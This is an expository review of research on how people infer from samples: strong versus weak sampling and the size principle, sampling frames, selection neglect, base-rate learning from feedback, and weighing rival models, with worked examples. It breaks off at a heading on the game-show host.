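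In their model, each example is strongly sampled with probability θ and weakly sampled otherwise:

P(x | h) = (1 − θ)/|X| + θ/|h| if *x* is in *h*, and 0 if it is not

Suppose there are 100 possible items, and a narrow category of 10 lies inside a broad category of 50. With θ = 0.2, an example from the narrow category has a probability of 0.8/100 + 0.2/10 = 0.028 if the narrow category is correct, and 0.8/100 + 0.2/50 = 0.012 if the broad one is. The ratio of these probabilities is 2.33 for one example and 12.7 for three. The last column below gives the probability that the broad category is correct after three examples, if both categories were equally likely at the start.

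| θ | Odds for the narrow category after one example | After three | Probability of the broad category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 125 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 49 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 2.3 | 12.7 | 7% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Navarro and colleagues suggest treating *n* examples as θ*n* strongly sampled ones. That approximation is poor here, since three examples would count as 0.6 of a strongly sampled one and give odds of only 2.6. If the narrow category is correct, an example that falls in it has a 71% chance of having been strongly sampled, even though θ is 20%, because strong sampling is more likely than weak sampling to produce any particular member of that category.

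Assuming even a little strong sampling also has a large effect if examples keep arriving. A learner with θ = 0.01 needs 64 examples to reach odds of 125 to 1, whereas a learner with θ = 0 never reaches them. However, the model treats each example separately, and a doubt about how the whole sample was drawn has a different effect.

### Adults who had to guess

To find out what people assume, Navarro and colleagues gave 22 students in Adelaide three problems, about the temperatures at which a bacterium survives, the soil acidity that gives a flower its colour, and the hours at which an animal forages. Each problem showed a scale with marks at a few points where the property held, and the students estimated the probability that it held at 24 other points. The researchers then twice added more marks and asked again.

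A single round of answers can't determine θ, because a person who expects narrow ranges and a person who assumes strong sampling will both give low probabilities to points just outside the marks. If new marks then appear between the old ones, only the person who assumes some strong sampling will become more doubtful about the points outside.

Most students became more doubtful, but only slightly. When new marks left the edge of the range unchanged, 17 of the 22 students lowered their estimates for the points beyond it, and the average drop was 2.3 percentage points. The best-fitting value of θ varied widely between students. In the bacteria problem, for example, it was 0.02 for one student and 0.47 for another, while in the foraging problem it was 1 for some students. The values were mostly low in the bacteria and soil problems and mostly higher in the foraging problem.

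The foraging problem differed from the others in two ways. It started with one mark and went up to five, while the others went up to ten. Its story was also about an animal's habits, whereas the other two suggested an experimenter choosing which temperatures or soils to test, which would be weak sampling. A second experiment, with 20 people, varied the marks and the story independently. The participants imagined themselves as explorers. For eight of them, a local guide offered examples of the food, and a helpful guide would presumably choose only good ones. The other 12 read that they had gathered the food themselves, more or less at random.

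The story had no detectable effect on θ (p = 0.95). The pattern of marks seemed to matter, though that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). With groups of 8 and 12, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the story.

The parameter θ may measure something besides beliefs about sampling. Grether's model has an exponent *c* on the likelihood ratio, which is below 1 for people who infer too little from evidence. In the worked example, someone who is certain of strong sampling but has a *c* of 0.53 reaches the same odds of 12.7 as someone with θ = 0.2 who follows Bayes' rule. Navarro and colleagues note that low values of θ resemble this general conservatism. If conservatism were the whole explanation, a story about a guide should make very little difference.

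### Seeing the examples drawn

Infants respond to the sampling process when they can watch it. In *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010) showed 15-month-olds a box of 16 blue and yellow balls with a transparent front. The experimenter took out one or more blue balls and squeezed each to make it squeak. She then handed the infant a yellow ball, which didn't squeak. The researchers recorded whether the infant squeezed it, which would suggest that the infant expected a squeak.

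Let β be the share of blue balls in the box. If every ball squeaks, the probability of drawing *n* blue ones is about βⁿ, whether the experimenter is looking for squeaky balls or picking at random. If only the blue balls squeak, it is 1 if she is looking for squeaky balls and βⁿ if she is not. With a prior probability α that she is looking for squeaky balls, the likelihood ratio for "all the balls squeak" over "only the blue ones do" is

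L = βⁿ / (α + (1 − α)βⁿ)

When α is 1, this is the size principle, and if a quarter of the balls are blue, each blue ball drawn cuts the odds that all the balls squeak to a quarter of what they were. When α is 0, L is always 1. The table uses α = ½ except in the last row, where the experimenter shook the box upside down until three balls fell out, so α is 0.

| Balls in the box | Blue balls that came out | L | Infants who squeezed the yellow ball |
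| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 blue, 4 yellow | Three, by hand | 0.59 | 80% |
| 4 blue, 12 yellow | Three, by hand | 0.03 | 33%, and 38% in a repeat |
| 4 blue, 12 yellow | Two, by hand | 0.12 | 47% |
| 4 blue, 12 yellow | One, by hand | 0.40 | 82% |
| 4 blue, 12 yellow | Three, by shaking | 1.00 | 76% |

The shaken-box result is the most striking, because those infants saw the same three balls come out of the same box as the infants in the second row. When the experimenter squeezed a single blue ball six times, 82% of infants still squeezed the yellow one, so they weren't just getting bored with squeezing. Each group had only about 15 to 17 infants, so the percentages are rough, but the pattern follows the formula closely.

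These results rule out the idea that infants assume weak sampling by default. They don't show whether infants assume strong sampling (α = 1) or start undecided (α = ½) and work out the sampling process along with the property, because the two values of α give similar predictions here.

Older children and adults also seem to care who picks the examples. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) proposed that people learn words by Bayesian inference from a few positive examples. In a companion study the same year, they taught people a new word using three objects of the same narrow kind. A teacher who knew the word pointed out all three objects to some people, while others saw one and picked the other two themselves. These learners didn't yet know what the word meant, so their choices could not depend on its meaning, which makes the sampling weak. As predicted, people applied the word more narrowly when the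 teacher had chosen the objects.

The original study had only 14 adults and 24 children. Lewis and Frank (2016), in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated it five times with adults, four times online and once in person. All five results went in the predicted direction, but only two were statistically significant. One of these came from the largest study, for which they recruited 500 people and fixed the sample size in advance. Pooling all the results, including the original ones, gives a standardised effect (Cohen's *d*) of 0.53, which is conventionally considered medium and is about a third of the original estimate for adults.

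Even this may be slightly too low. To keep the examples identical in both groups, Lewis and Frank excluded learners who picked objects of another kind. Those people were probably the most open to a broad meaning, so excluding them would make the remaining learners look more like the people with a teacher.

Memory also affects how people generalise. Lewis and Frank report that Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) found that extra examples of one narrow kind did not make people apply a word more narrowly when the examples appeared one after another instead of all together. The size principle does not distinguish between these two ways of presenting examples. Spencer and colleagues belong to a school that explains word learning by attention and memory rather than rational inference.

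### Making the story explicit

The participants in the word-learning study saw someone choose the examples, while Navarro's explorers only read a hint about it. Vong, Hendrickson and colleagues (2013), in *The role of sampling assumptions in generalization with multiple categories*, tested whether a more explicit written story would work. They recruited 318 people online for a version of the bacteria problem. Some read that scientists had selected temperatures where they had found the bacteria alive, which suggests strong sampling. Others read that an automated process had tested the bacteria at different temperatures. This time, people generalised less after reading about the scientists, and their fitted values of θ changed accordingly, so θ cannot measure only general conservatism.

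Vong and colleagues also wanted to know why models of categorisation had succeeded without assuming strong sampling. Those models typically judge an item by its total similarity to remembered examples, so seeing more examples of one of two categories should make a borderline item seem more likely to belong to that category. Under strong sampling, the item should seem less likely to belong to it if the new examples fall within the range of the old ones. The researchers therefore added a task with two competing bacteria, one found at low temperatures and the other at high temperatures.

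Adding a few examples changed people's estimates little. Among people who had read about the scientists, estimates fell significantly in only one of three comparisons. In a follow-up with many more examples, estimates fell clearly both in the task with one bacterium (47 people) and in the task with two (44 people). So people do narrow their generalisations as the size principle predicts, but slowly enough that an ordinary experiment could miss it.

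Another way to make a story convincing is to add examples that fit it. In the experiment by Hayes and colleagues on diverse evidence, 184 people read that three kinds of animal shared a property and rated how likely it was that, for example, all mammals had it. One group read that somebody had chosen the examples to illustrate the variety of living things with the property. The other group read that a student had opened a book at random pages, and some of this group's questions included odd combinations such as chickens, condors and coconuts. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 4.33 with deliberate choice and 5.23 with random choice. The difference was largest for similar animals, such as rabbits, raccoons and squirrels.

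The instructions for the first group go beyond strong sampling, though. Three small furry animals are stronger evidence that the property is confined to such animals when someone trying to illustrate variety chose them than when they were drawn at random from a list. About 30% of the people in this group missed or ignored this evidence and gave much the same ratings whether the three animals were similar or diverse.

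### Chosen for the property or for the kind

A biologist might collect only small birds and test them for an enzyme, or she might screen animals of every kind and keep those that have it. If she ends up with 20 small birds that have the enzyme, the two methods justify different conclusions. Psychologists call such restrictions on what enters a sample *sampling frames*. Selecting by kind of animal is a *category frame*, and selecting by whether the animal has the enzyme is a *property frame*.

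Suppose that a quarter of the animals on an island are small birds, and compare the hypothesis that only small birds have the enzyme with the hypothesis that all the animals do. Without a frame, a randomly chosen animal has a probability of ¼ of being a small bird with the enzyme under either hypothesis. To take account of the frame, we divide this by the probability that an animal gets into the sample at all:

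P(case | h, frame) = P(case | h) / P(an animal passes the frame | h)

Under the category frame, a quarter of the animals pass whichever hypothesis is true, so seeing small birds doesn't change the odds. Under the property frame, a quarter pass if only small birds have the enzyme, and all pass if every animal has it. The probability that an animal that passes is a small bird is then 1 under the narrow hypothesis and ¼ under the broad one, as with strong sampling. After 20 small birds, the odds have shifted towards the narrow hypothesis by a factor of about a trillion.

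In *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019) tested whether people take account of how a sample was selected. They showed 100 students 20 small birds with "plaxium blood". Half the students read that there had been time to sample only small birds (the category frame), and half read that the sample included only animals that had passed a screening test for plaxium (the property frame). Students given the property frame were less willing to extend plaxium to other animals, and the results were about 14 times as probable if the frame mattered as if it didn't. Some students also saw five other animals without plaxium. This sharply reduced generalisation under the category frame but had no clear effect under the property frame, where the absence of other animals among the 20 had already suggested that they lacked plaxium.

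In a second experiment, 225 people learned about rocks that a robot had collected on an imaginary planet. For one group, the robot had a claw that could pick up only small rocks. For the other, it had a camera that detected plaxium (the property frame). After two small rocks with plaxium, there was no clear difference between the groups. After six and after 12, the property-frame group was clearly less willing than the claw group to believe that large rocks contained plaxium. This pattern is reasonable, because two small rocks in a row could easily be a coincidence. Hayes and other colleagues found the same effect of sample size in a 2023 study of who is sensitive to selection biases.

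People were less good at combining the frame with a base rate. Under the property frame, the lack of large rocks is informative only if large rocks are common enough that some should have turned up. In the third experiment, 789 people saw nine small rocks after learning that one size was about six times as common as the other. Nine small rocks in a row favour "only small rocks have plaxium" over "all rocks do" by a factor of 4 if small rocks are the common kind, and by a factor of about 40 million if large rocks are. But the frame made about the same difference in both cases, and three similar experiments had much the same result.

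The predicted pattern appeared in a fourth experiment, with 423 people, after the researchers raised the ratio to about 25 to 1 and added a screen showing it. Because they made both changes at once, it is unclear which one helped. People in the third experiment had taken some account of the base rate, since they were somewhat more willing to generalise to large rocks when these were rare, but they missed that a base rate can explain why something is absent from a sample.

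### Changing the story afterwards

People sometimes learn how a sample was collected only after drawing conclusions from it. In an earlier study by Keith Ransom and colleagues, a frame made much less difference when people learned about it after seeing the examples. Hayes, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Changing your mind about the data*, suspected that the unfamiliar rocks in that study had caused this, so they returned to small birds. Across 281 people, the average rating on a 10-point scale was 5.15 with the category frame and 4.38 with the property frame, and the timing made little difference.

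They then tested whether people could replace one account of how the birds were collected with another. Everyone saw 12 small birds with plaxium and learned which of two robots had collected them. One robot could pick up only small birds, and the other detected plaxium. After seeing the birds, some people read that there had been a mix-up and that the other robot had collected them.

| Frame | Average rating, 200 people | Average rating, 560 people |
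| --- | --- | --- |
| Category throughout | 5.32 | 5.39 |
| Property throughout | 4.66 | 4.65 |
| Category, corrected to property | 4.59 | 4.70 |
| Property, corrected to category | 5.43 | 5.53 |

People who read the correction answered almost exactly like those who had known the true frame from the start. The 200 people in the first of these experiments saw the birds again with the correction. The 560 in the second did not, and half of them had not known that there was another robot. People must therefore remember enough about the sample to reinterpret it, not just the conclusion they drew from it.

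The correction was about as helpful as a correction can be, since it came within minutes, gave the real explanation, and included an instruction to disregard earlier conclusions. Studies of misinformation have found that false beliefs persist much more when a correction denies the old explanation without offering a new one. Someone who learns that a sampling story is false, but not how the data were really sampled, may do much worse.

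The frames shifted the ratings by less than a point on average, though by more for animals unlike small birds. If small birds are a quarter of the island's animals, a sample of 12 under a property frame should change the odds by a factor of nearly 17 million. People adjust in the right direction, but by far less than the stated frame implies. They may not fully believe the frame, or they may believe it and underweight the evidence.

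### When people use the story they hear

In the experiments where people followed the story they heard, either the story gave a concrete reason why some cases could not appear, such as a robot's small claw, or people watched the sample being drawn. In the robot experiments, people also had to answer questions about the story, and those who got one wrong saw the instructions again. By contrast, the explorers in Navarro's experiment had to work out what a gift from a guide implied about the fruit they hadn't seen, and they generalised as if they hadn't thought about it.

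When people get a vague account of how the examples were sampled, or none at all, they have to make their own assumption, and there seems to be no single default. The assumptions of Navarro's students ranged from almost pure weak sampling to pure strong sampling, even though every example they saw was positive, which might have suggested strong sampling. In one of their 2024 experiments, Hayes and colleagues told 50 people nothing about how the birds were collected. These people's ratings were slightly more consistent with the property frame than with the category frame, but the researchers considered the comparison inconclusive.

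A clear account of how the data were sampled may not be enough for people to correct a bias they produced themselves. Hayes and colleagues point to studies in which participants chose what to look at, got an unrepresentative sample, and had trouble correcting for it. People also took samples at face value in economic experiments on filtered data. In the frame experiments, the researchers pointed out the filter, so participants only had to work out its implications, which is easier than noticing a filter themselves.

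Some people need help understanding sampling frames. *Training Sensitivity to Biased Samples in Inductive Reasoning* describes two experiments that trained people with worked examples and practice. In the first, people who trained on one frame became more sensitive to it than people who had no training. In the second, everyone trained on both frames and took a test before and after. Only those who had understood the frames poorly at the start improved.

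## Whether people notice biased samples and correct a mistaken model

Outside experiments on sampling frames, people usually have to notice for themselves that a sample has been filtered. A newspaper reports burglaries but not the streets where nothing happened, so a reader who treats its stories as a fair sample of the city will overestimate how common burglary is. Psychologists and economists use the term *selection neglect* for treating a filtered sample as if it were random. Experiments with long runs of feedback suggest that many people don't correct this mistake even as more evidence comes in.

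### A case known to be unusual

In 1980 Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett tested whether people discount an example when they know it is unusual. Participants read a magazine article about a woman who had been on welfare for many years and ran her life badly. Some also read figures that made her look typical, while others read that most people leave welfare far sooner than she had. Both groups thought less of welfare recipients than people who had not read the article did, and which figures they had read made little difference. In a second experiment, people watched an interview with a supposed prison guard who came across as either humane or brutal. Their opinion of guards in general moved towards their impression of him, even when they had been told that he was unlike most guards.

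These participants did not have to detect a bias in the sample, since the researchers had told them the case was atypical. But the experiments measured attitudes, and there is no correct attitude to compare the answers with. Someone could also reasonably conclude from one brutal guard that prisons tolerate such people. Still, it is hard to justify giving an example described as unusual almost the same weight as one described as typical.

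In 2000, the psychologist Klaus Fiedler offered the general explanation that people judge the contents of a sample fairly accurately but rarely consider how the sample came about, a tendency he calls metacognitive myopia. In one of his experiments, people could look up patients in a card file to estimate how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer. When the file grouped patients by test result, the estimates were roughly right. When it grouped them by whether they had cancer, people took similar numbers of cards from each group, and their estimates were far too high.

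Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the women have cancer, and that the test is positive for 80% of those with cancer and 10% of those without. About 7% of the women with a positive result then have cancer. Someone who takes 50 cards from each group will find 40 positive results among the women with cancer and 5 among the rest, so 89% of the positive results in the sample belong to women with cancer. That figure is correct for the cards but wrong for the patients, because taking 50 from each group raised the share with cancer from 1% to 50%. A person who answers 89% seems to have neglected the base rate but may have counted every card correctly.

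### Numbers that stay hidden

A card file doesn't show whether people overlook the selection or see it and can't correct for it. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) reports an experiment designed to separate the two. The computer draws six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and the participant estimates their average. After seeing one of the six, the participant guesses whether the average is above or below 100. The computer then shows more of the numbers, favouring those that agree with the guess. If the guess was "above", it shows every remaining number above 100 and adds lower ones only if it would otherwise show fewer than three. Participants have to answer questions about these rules correctly before starting.

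Any number that stays hidden after a guess of "above" must be 50, 70 or 90, and the average of these is 70. In one task, a participant who followed the first number saw 150, then 110, 150 and 110. These four numbers average 130, but counting the two hidden numbers as 70 each lowers the best estimate to 110. In a control group of 40 people, who saw a 70 on the screen in place of each hidden number, the median answer was 110. The median was 120 among the 74 people who had to think of the hidden numbers themselves.

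Enke measures neglect as the weight χ in

estimate = (1 − χ) × correct estimate + χ × average of the visible numbers

The average χ was 0.49, but people varied widely. Of the 224 people across three versions of the experiment, about a third came close to the correct rule and 51 (23%) averaged the numbers they could see. Many of the others followed no consistent rule, though their answers also leaned towards the visible average.

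Most participants could have made the correction. When asked directly for the average of numbers drawn from above or below 100, almost 80% got it right. An on-screen hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown lowered the average χ from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10. Neglect also fell by 0.2 to 0.3 when the visible numbers were easier to average, although the hidden numbers were equally easy to fill in, being 70s in both versions. People who are busy with arithmetic seem less likely to think about what is missing. The hint didn't eliminate the neglect, so some people probably had trouble with the logic too.

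Part of this neglect occurs even without selection. In another version, the computer drew eight numbers and showed four of them at random. The hidden numbers then average 100, so the best estimate is halfway between 100 and the average of the visible four. Participants ignored the hidden numbers about as much as before. This is close to base-rate neglect, because the known range of the numbers is the prior for each hidden one.

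### When the rule is unknown

López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, varied how much people knew about how the sample was filtered. Each of 186 students had a virtual urn of 100 red and blue balls. The number of red balls was equally likely to be 10, 40 or 60. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls with replacement and showed every red one, but showed each blue one with a probability of 10%. The student then guessed the number of red balls in the urn and stated how likely the guess was to be right.

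A third of the students knew this rule. Another third knew that they would see only some of the five draws, but not how the computer chose them. The rest knew only that they would see between zero and five balls in each round.

| | Knew the rule | Knew only that some draws were hidden | Knew of no hidden draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guesses of 60 red balls | 31% | 53% | 57% |
| Average guess in the last round | 36.6 | 51.0 | 49.8 |
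| Students who won the prize for accuracy | 55% | 47% | 39% |

A third of urns should have 60 red balls and the expected number is 36.7, so the students who knew the rule showed no selection neglect as a group. They did better than Enke's participants, who also knew the rule, perhaps because the students' task was easier. Every hidden ball was blue, so a student who saw two red balls could infer that the other three were blue. The test was coarse, with only three possible answers, and the students chose the answer best supported by the draws only 57% of the time.

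The students who didn't know the rule guessed as if they had seen a random sample, and knowing that some draws were hidden made no significant difference. Yet they could have detected the filter from the balls they saw. Fifty draws from an urn with 40 red balls produce about 20 red balls and 30 blue ones, but the student sees all 20 red balls and only 3 of the blue ones. Even an urn with 60 red balls, the most any urn had, would yield 20 or more red balls in a random sample of 23 only about once in 200 tries.

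A student who noticed this should have become less certain. Instead, average confidence rose over the ten rounds and was about as high as among the students who knew the rule. The rise alone is not evidence of selection neglect, since it also occurred in the group that showed none, and López-Pérez and colleagues think that people may just have felt they understood the task better with practice. The similar confidence levels are better evidence, because students who were unsure how the computer chose the balls should have been less confident than those who knew, and apparently they were not. However, students earned nothing for stating their confidence accurately, so these figures may be rough.

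López-Pérez and colleagues suspect that people simplify the problem because they can't reason with a rule they don't know, and not necessarily because they fail to suspect a bias. In their model, a person gives zero probability to any filter whose workings are unknown and otherwise follows Bayes' rule. Such a person can never discover the filter, however many red balls appear. The more reflective students followed this pattern more closely, so they were more likely to overestimate the red balls when the rule was unknown. Training in statistics made no difference.

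### Two hundred rounds of feedback

In these experiments, people had to infer the evidence that would have corrected them, but Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, showed participants that evidence directly. They rewrote the cab problem as one about 100 projects, of which 15 are successes, and a test that gives the right result 80% of the time. In each round, the computer picked a project at random and tested it. The participant stated how likely the project was to be a success if the test was positive and if it was negative. The correct answers are 41% and 4%. The participant then saw the test result and whether the project had succeeded, and the computer picked again from the same 100. Participants did this for 200 rounds, with all past results listed on the screen and a chance of winning $25 for accurate answers.

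Half of the 128 students knew the 15% and the 80%. They could have given the correct answers immediately, but only 5% did, while 56% answered 80% and 20%, ignoring the base rate completely. The other half didn't know either figure and could only learn from the outcomes.

After 200 rounds, the students who had known the figures from the start were further from the truth than the other group. Their average estimate of the chance that a project with a positive test would succeed had fallen from 64% to 54%, while the other group's average was 46%. The table includes three later versions of the experiment.

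| What students knew | Average answer after a positive test, round 200 |
| --- | --- |
| Base rate and accuracy | 54% |
| Neither figure | 46% |
| Both figures, and that their first answers were wrong | 43% |
| Both figures, with a running table of results | 44% |
| Neither figure, with a running table of results | 41% |
| Correct answer | 41% |

The difference between the first two groups came from the students who began by ignoring the base rate. The other students who knew the figures ended up with about the same average as the group that didn't know them. By the last round, about a third of the students who knew the figures were within ten points of 80% and 20%, and another third were within ten points of the frequencies they had observed. Some had changed their answers gradually, while others had switched all at once after a long run of contrary results, as they would under some formal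 rules for abandoning a model.

The feedback was clear evidence against the answer of 80%. A typical student saw 59 positive tests in 200 rounds, and about 24 of those projects succeeded. If the true rate had been 80%, about 47 would have. A result of 24 out of 59 is about three billion times as probable at a true rate of 41% as at 80%. It takes about 35 rounds to see ten positive tests, and four successes among those ten are already about 45 times as probable at 41% as at 80%.

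Earlier researchers had mostly found that experience helps. *Online Appendix for Mental Models and Learning*, by Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, discusses a 1982 study in which Christensen-Szalanski and Beach found that people used a base rate after seeing cases that showed both the outcome and the evidence. People who saw only how common the outcome was, and were given a figure for the reliability of the evidence, did not use the base rate. But Esponda and colleagues found no earlier experiment in which people knew all the figures and then got repeated feedback on the same problem. Without one, nobody could tell whether having the figures hindered learning.

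### Confidence and attention

Students may have learned little because they were sure of their first answer. To test this, Esponda and colleagues ran a version in which the computer told students after the first round if their answers were wrong, but not what the correct answers were or whether theirs were too high or too low. The final average fell to 43%, and the students who had begun with 80% and 20% now learned about as well as the others, so they had already been able to learn from the feedback.

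Another version measured how much feedback people wanted. At any point, students could lock in their answers for the remaining rounds, although this didn't let them leave earlier. Of the students who knew the figures, half chose to see more than 20 rounds and 4% saw all 200. Of those who didn't know the figures, 94% saw more than 20 rounds and 31% saw all 200.

Stopping early was not always a mistake, since someone who knows the figures needs less feedback to reach the right answer. Among the students who knew the figures, those who began by ignoring the base rate locked in slightly later than the rest. Twelve of them kept to 80% and 20% throughout, and they watched an average of 61 rounds before locking in. By then a student would typically have seen about 18 positive tests with 7 successes, half the 14 that an answer of 80% implies. These students looked at the feedback but seem not to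 have tallied the results.

The running table showed how often each combination of test result and outcome had occurred, and what share of the projects with a positive test had succeeded, so students didn't have to add up the results themselves. With the table, students who knew the figures reached an average of 44%, though 8% of them still answered 80% and 20% in both the first round and the last. Esponda and colleagues cite a similar result outside the laboratory, from a 2014 study of Indonesian seaweed farmers by Rema Hanna and colleagues. The farmers had long overlooked the importance of the size of the pods they planted. Raw data from trials didn't change what they did, but a summary of the results helped.

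To separate confidence from attention, Esponda and colleagues fitted a simple learning model:

answer = (η × first answer + σ × *n* × *f*) / (η + σ × *n*)

Here *n* is the number of positive tests seen so far, and *f* is the share of them that were for successful projects. Confidence, η, is the number of observations that a person's first answer is worth to them, and σ is the share of the feedback that they take in. For answers after a positive test, the students who knew the figures had an η of 4.2 and a σ of 0.10, while those who didn't had an η of 2.2 and a σ of 0.18. At a σ of 0.10, 59 positive tests changed the answers of the students who knew the figures only as much as 6 would have if they had taken in all the feedback.

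With these values, the formula gives final answers of 51% and 44%, slightly below the actual averages. If the students who knew the figures had kept the same confidence in their first answers but been as attentive as the others, they would have reached about 47.5%, closing half of the gap. Confidence and inattention therefore seem to matter about equally. This conclusion assumes that students with a running table took in all of it, because the estimates of η come from the table versions.

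Looking harder at the visible evidence would have helped people who answered 80%, because the results that contradicted their answer were on the screen. It would not have been enough in the selection experiments, where the students who saw mostly red balls were looking at a filtered sample. The more of it they saw, the worse they did. Among those who knew only that some draws were hidden, the average guess rose from 41 red balls in the first round to 51 in the last. They needed to doubt the sample enough to ask why it contained so few blue balls.

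The type of feedback also matters. Enke gave one group six extra tasks and revealed the true average after each round, but the group's neglect did not decrease. When the hidden numbers are random, people can easily blame a wrong estimate on bad luck, which they can't do when told that their answer is incorrect. In an earlier series of Enke's experiments, participants saw the estimates of two other people who had received the same numbers and could then revise their own. Most kept their original estimate, even though different evidence could not explain the disagreement.

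### Applying the lesson elsewhere

Students whose answers moved towards 41% may have understood that they had left out the base rate, or they may have just copied the frequencies they saw. To find out, Esponda and colleagues first showed everyone in the two original groups so much tabulated feedback that nearly all reached the correct answers. They then gave both groups a new problem with a base rate of 95% and a test that is right 85% of the time. This time both groups knew the figures and received no feedback.

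Students who had not known the figures in the first problem did better on that problem but worse on the next, where 47% of them ignored the new base rate, compared with 25% of those who had known the figures. The students who had known the figures had seen their own calculation fail and could learn from it, while the others had never had any figures to misuse. Even so, the average answers of those who had known the figures were still too low, at 85% after a positive test and 41% after a negative one, when the correct answers are 99% and 77%.

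Esponda and colleagues also used a voting game to test whether the result was specific to base rates. Option 1 pays $6, and option 2 pays either $0 or $10. Option 2 wins only if a computer also votes for it, and the computer does so only when option 2 pays $10. Voting for option 2 therefore earns either $6 or $10, never less than voting for option 1, although it can look like a gamble between $0 and $10. After 99 rounds of feedback, 57% of the people who knew the payoffs and the computer's rule voted for option 2, compared with 75% of those who didn't (130 people in each group).

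People who knew the rules had been more confident in their first vote, with an average confidence rating of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.6 in the other group. When the researchers described the same options in a more complicated way, confidence among people who knew the rules fell to 3.4, and 70% of them ended up voting for option 2. This supports the explanation based on confidence, although a complicated description may also make people read more carefully.

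A replication would be useful, because the central comparison involves only 64 students in each group. Dong, Huang and Yu (2026), in *Pre-Analysis Plan*, describe one with 240 students, half of whom face a harder problem with three kinds of project. Of 100 projects, 10 are successes, 25 are neutral and 65 are failures, and the test is positive for 80%, 45% and 15% of them respectively. After a positive test, the correct probabilities are about 28%, 39% and 34%. Someone who ignores the base rates and scales the three test percentages to add up to 100% would answer 57%, 32% and 11%. They also plan to ask people to recall how often each combination of result and outcome occurred, which checks attention more directly than the round in which someone locks in. The plan, dated May 2026, contains predictions but no results.

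### The patterns people find in data

The students who ignored the base rate had been given figures that made a particular mistake easy to make. Fréchette, Vespa and Yuksel (2025), in *Extracting Models From Data Sets*, instead studied what people conclude from data alone. They showed 230 students 11 sets of 27 observations. Each set came from an imaginary machine that has a red light and a blue light and sometimes makes a sound. The students took notes and later used them to predict from the lights whether the machine would make a sound.

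The students' predictions were right 71% of the time. The best possible rules would have been right 81% of the time, and always predicting a sound about 62%. When both mistakes were possible, students ignored a relevant light 24% of the time and relied on an irrelevant one 20% of the time. Many of those who ignored a relevant light also failed to use the base rate, although the sound occurred in well over half of the observations.

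Two students who had studied the same data made opposite predictions 28% of the time. Pairs who disagreed about one machine also tended to disagree about the next (correlation 0.34), so the disagreements were not just random slips. Differences in how the students took notes explain some of the disagreement. Only about half tried to summarise the patterns they would need later, and those who merely copied down observations found it harder to use them. As with the running table, the data were more useful in a form that answered the question.

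People may also keep believing in a pattern after further data has explained it away. In *Sticky Models*, Grass, Schirmer and Siemers (2025) tested this at the University of Bonn with 784 online participants. Participants studied 40 past projects, each with a colour, a playing card and an outcome. Projects of one colour succeeded 65% of the time and those of the other 35%, but only because colour and card tended to go together. Among projects with the same card, colour made no difference, while the card changed the success rate from 20% to 80%.

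One group saw the colours and outcomes first and the cards later, while the other saw the cards first and the colours later. Both groups ended up with the same table, but 79% of the people who had seen colour first thought that colour mattered when the card was held constant, compared with 69% of the others. The colour-first group also estimated colour's effect at 7.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 in the other group, when the correct figure was zero. Both groups gave about the same estimates for the effect of the card, so people who saw colour first learned the new pattern without fully giving up the old one.

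The order had a real effect, but it was small compared with the general confusion. Over two thirds of the people who had not started with colour also wrongly thought that colour had an effect of its own. Grass and colleagues found that only people who spent little time on the second stage compared with the first held on to their earlier view. This fits the idea that people who are satisfied with a model stop examining the data. But people chose how long to spend, and those who hurried through the second stage may have differed in other ways.

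### Choosing between rival accounts

Someone who considers two accounts of how the data arose still has to combine them. Bayes' rule requires weighting each account by its probability after seeing the data. Aina and Schneider (2026), in *Weighting Competing Models*, tested whether people do this. A computer picked one of two processes at random and used it to generate a signal. Participants saw the signal, both processes, and the correct answer under each process, so they only had to decide how much weight to give each answer.

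The earlier cab example shows what the common strategies imply. At the start, it was equally likely that there was a single witness or that an investigator had canvassed ten. The cab was 41% likely to be Green under the first account and 17% likely under the second, but the second account fitted a report of "Green" better.

| Strategy | Share of answers in the experiment | Answer to the cab problem |
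| --- | --- | --- |
| Use only the better-fitting account | 33% | 17% |
| Weigh both by their initial probabilities | 18% | 29% |
| Use only the worse-fitting account | 12% | 41% |
| Follow Bayes' rule | 8% | 23% |

The most common strategy was to choose the account that fitted better and ignore the other. People who kept the initial probabilities made the opposite error, because they didn't see that a signal can also be evidence about the process that produced it. Aina and Schneider attribute most choices of the worse-fitting account to mistakes in judging the fit. More than 40% of participants used the same strategy in all seven tasks.

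A person who always adopts the account that best fits the evidence can become more certain whatever the evidence is. Suppose a project is equally likely to succeed or fail, and a light will turn red or blue. On one account, the light turns red for 90% of successes and 50% of failures. On the other, it turns *blue* for 90% of successes and 50% of failures. If the light turns red, the first account fits better, and the person's estimate of the chance of success rises from 50% to 64%. If it turns blue, the second fits better, and the estimate also rises to 64%. But if the two accounts are equally likely beforehand, red and blue are equally common among successes and failures, so the estimate should stay at 50%.

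Under Bayes' rule, the possible posteriors must average out to the prior, so they can't all be above it or all be below it. In the experiment, people gave an answer for each of the two possible signals, and in half of these pairs both answers were above the prior or both were below it. The participants had no stake in the answer and no previous opinion, so the pattern doesn't require wishful thinking. Choosing the best-fitting account also remained the most common strategy when people had no initial probabilities for the two accounts, and when a third account on the screen gave exactly the answer that Bayes' rule requires.

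People who rely on one account may still know that it could be wrong. According to Fréchette and colleagues, Musolff and Zimmermann found in 2025 that people ignored uncertainty about which model was right when making estimates, especially when the models were complex, but acknowledged it when asked directly.

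## When the sampling process can be left out of the calculation

Knowing exactly how a sample was drawn doesn't always change the conclusion, so a reasoner still has to work out whether the sampling process affects the posterior. In the cab problem, the answer stayed at 41% when a police officer threw away every "Blue" report, but fell to 17% when an investigator questioned ten witnesses and forwarded one "Green" report.

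### The game-show host

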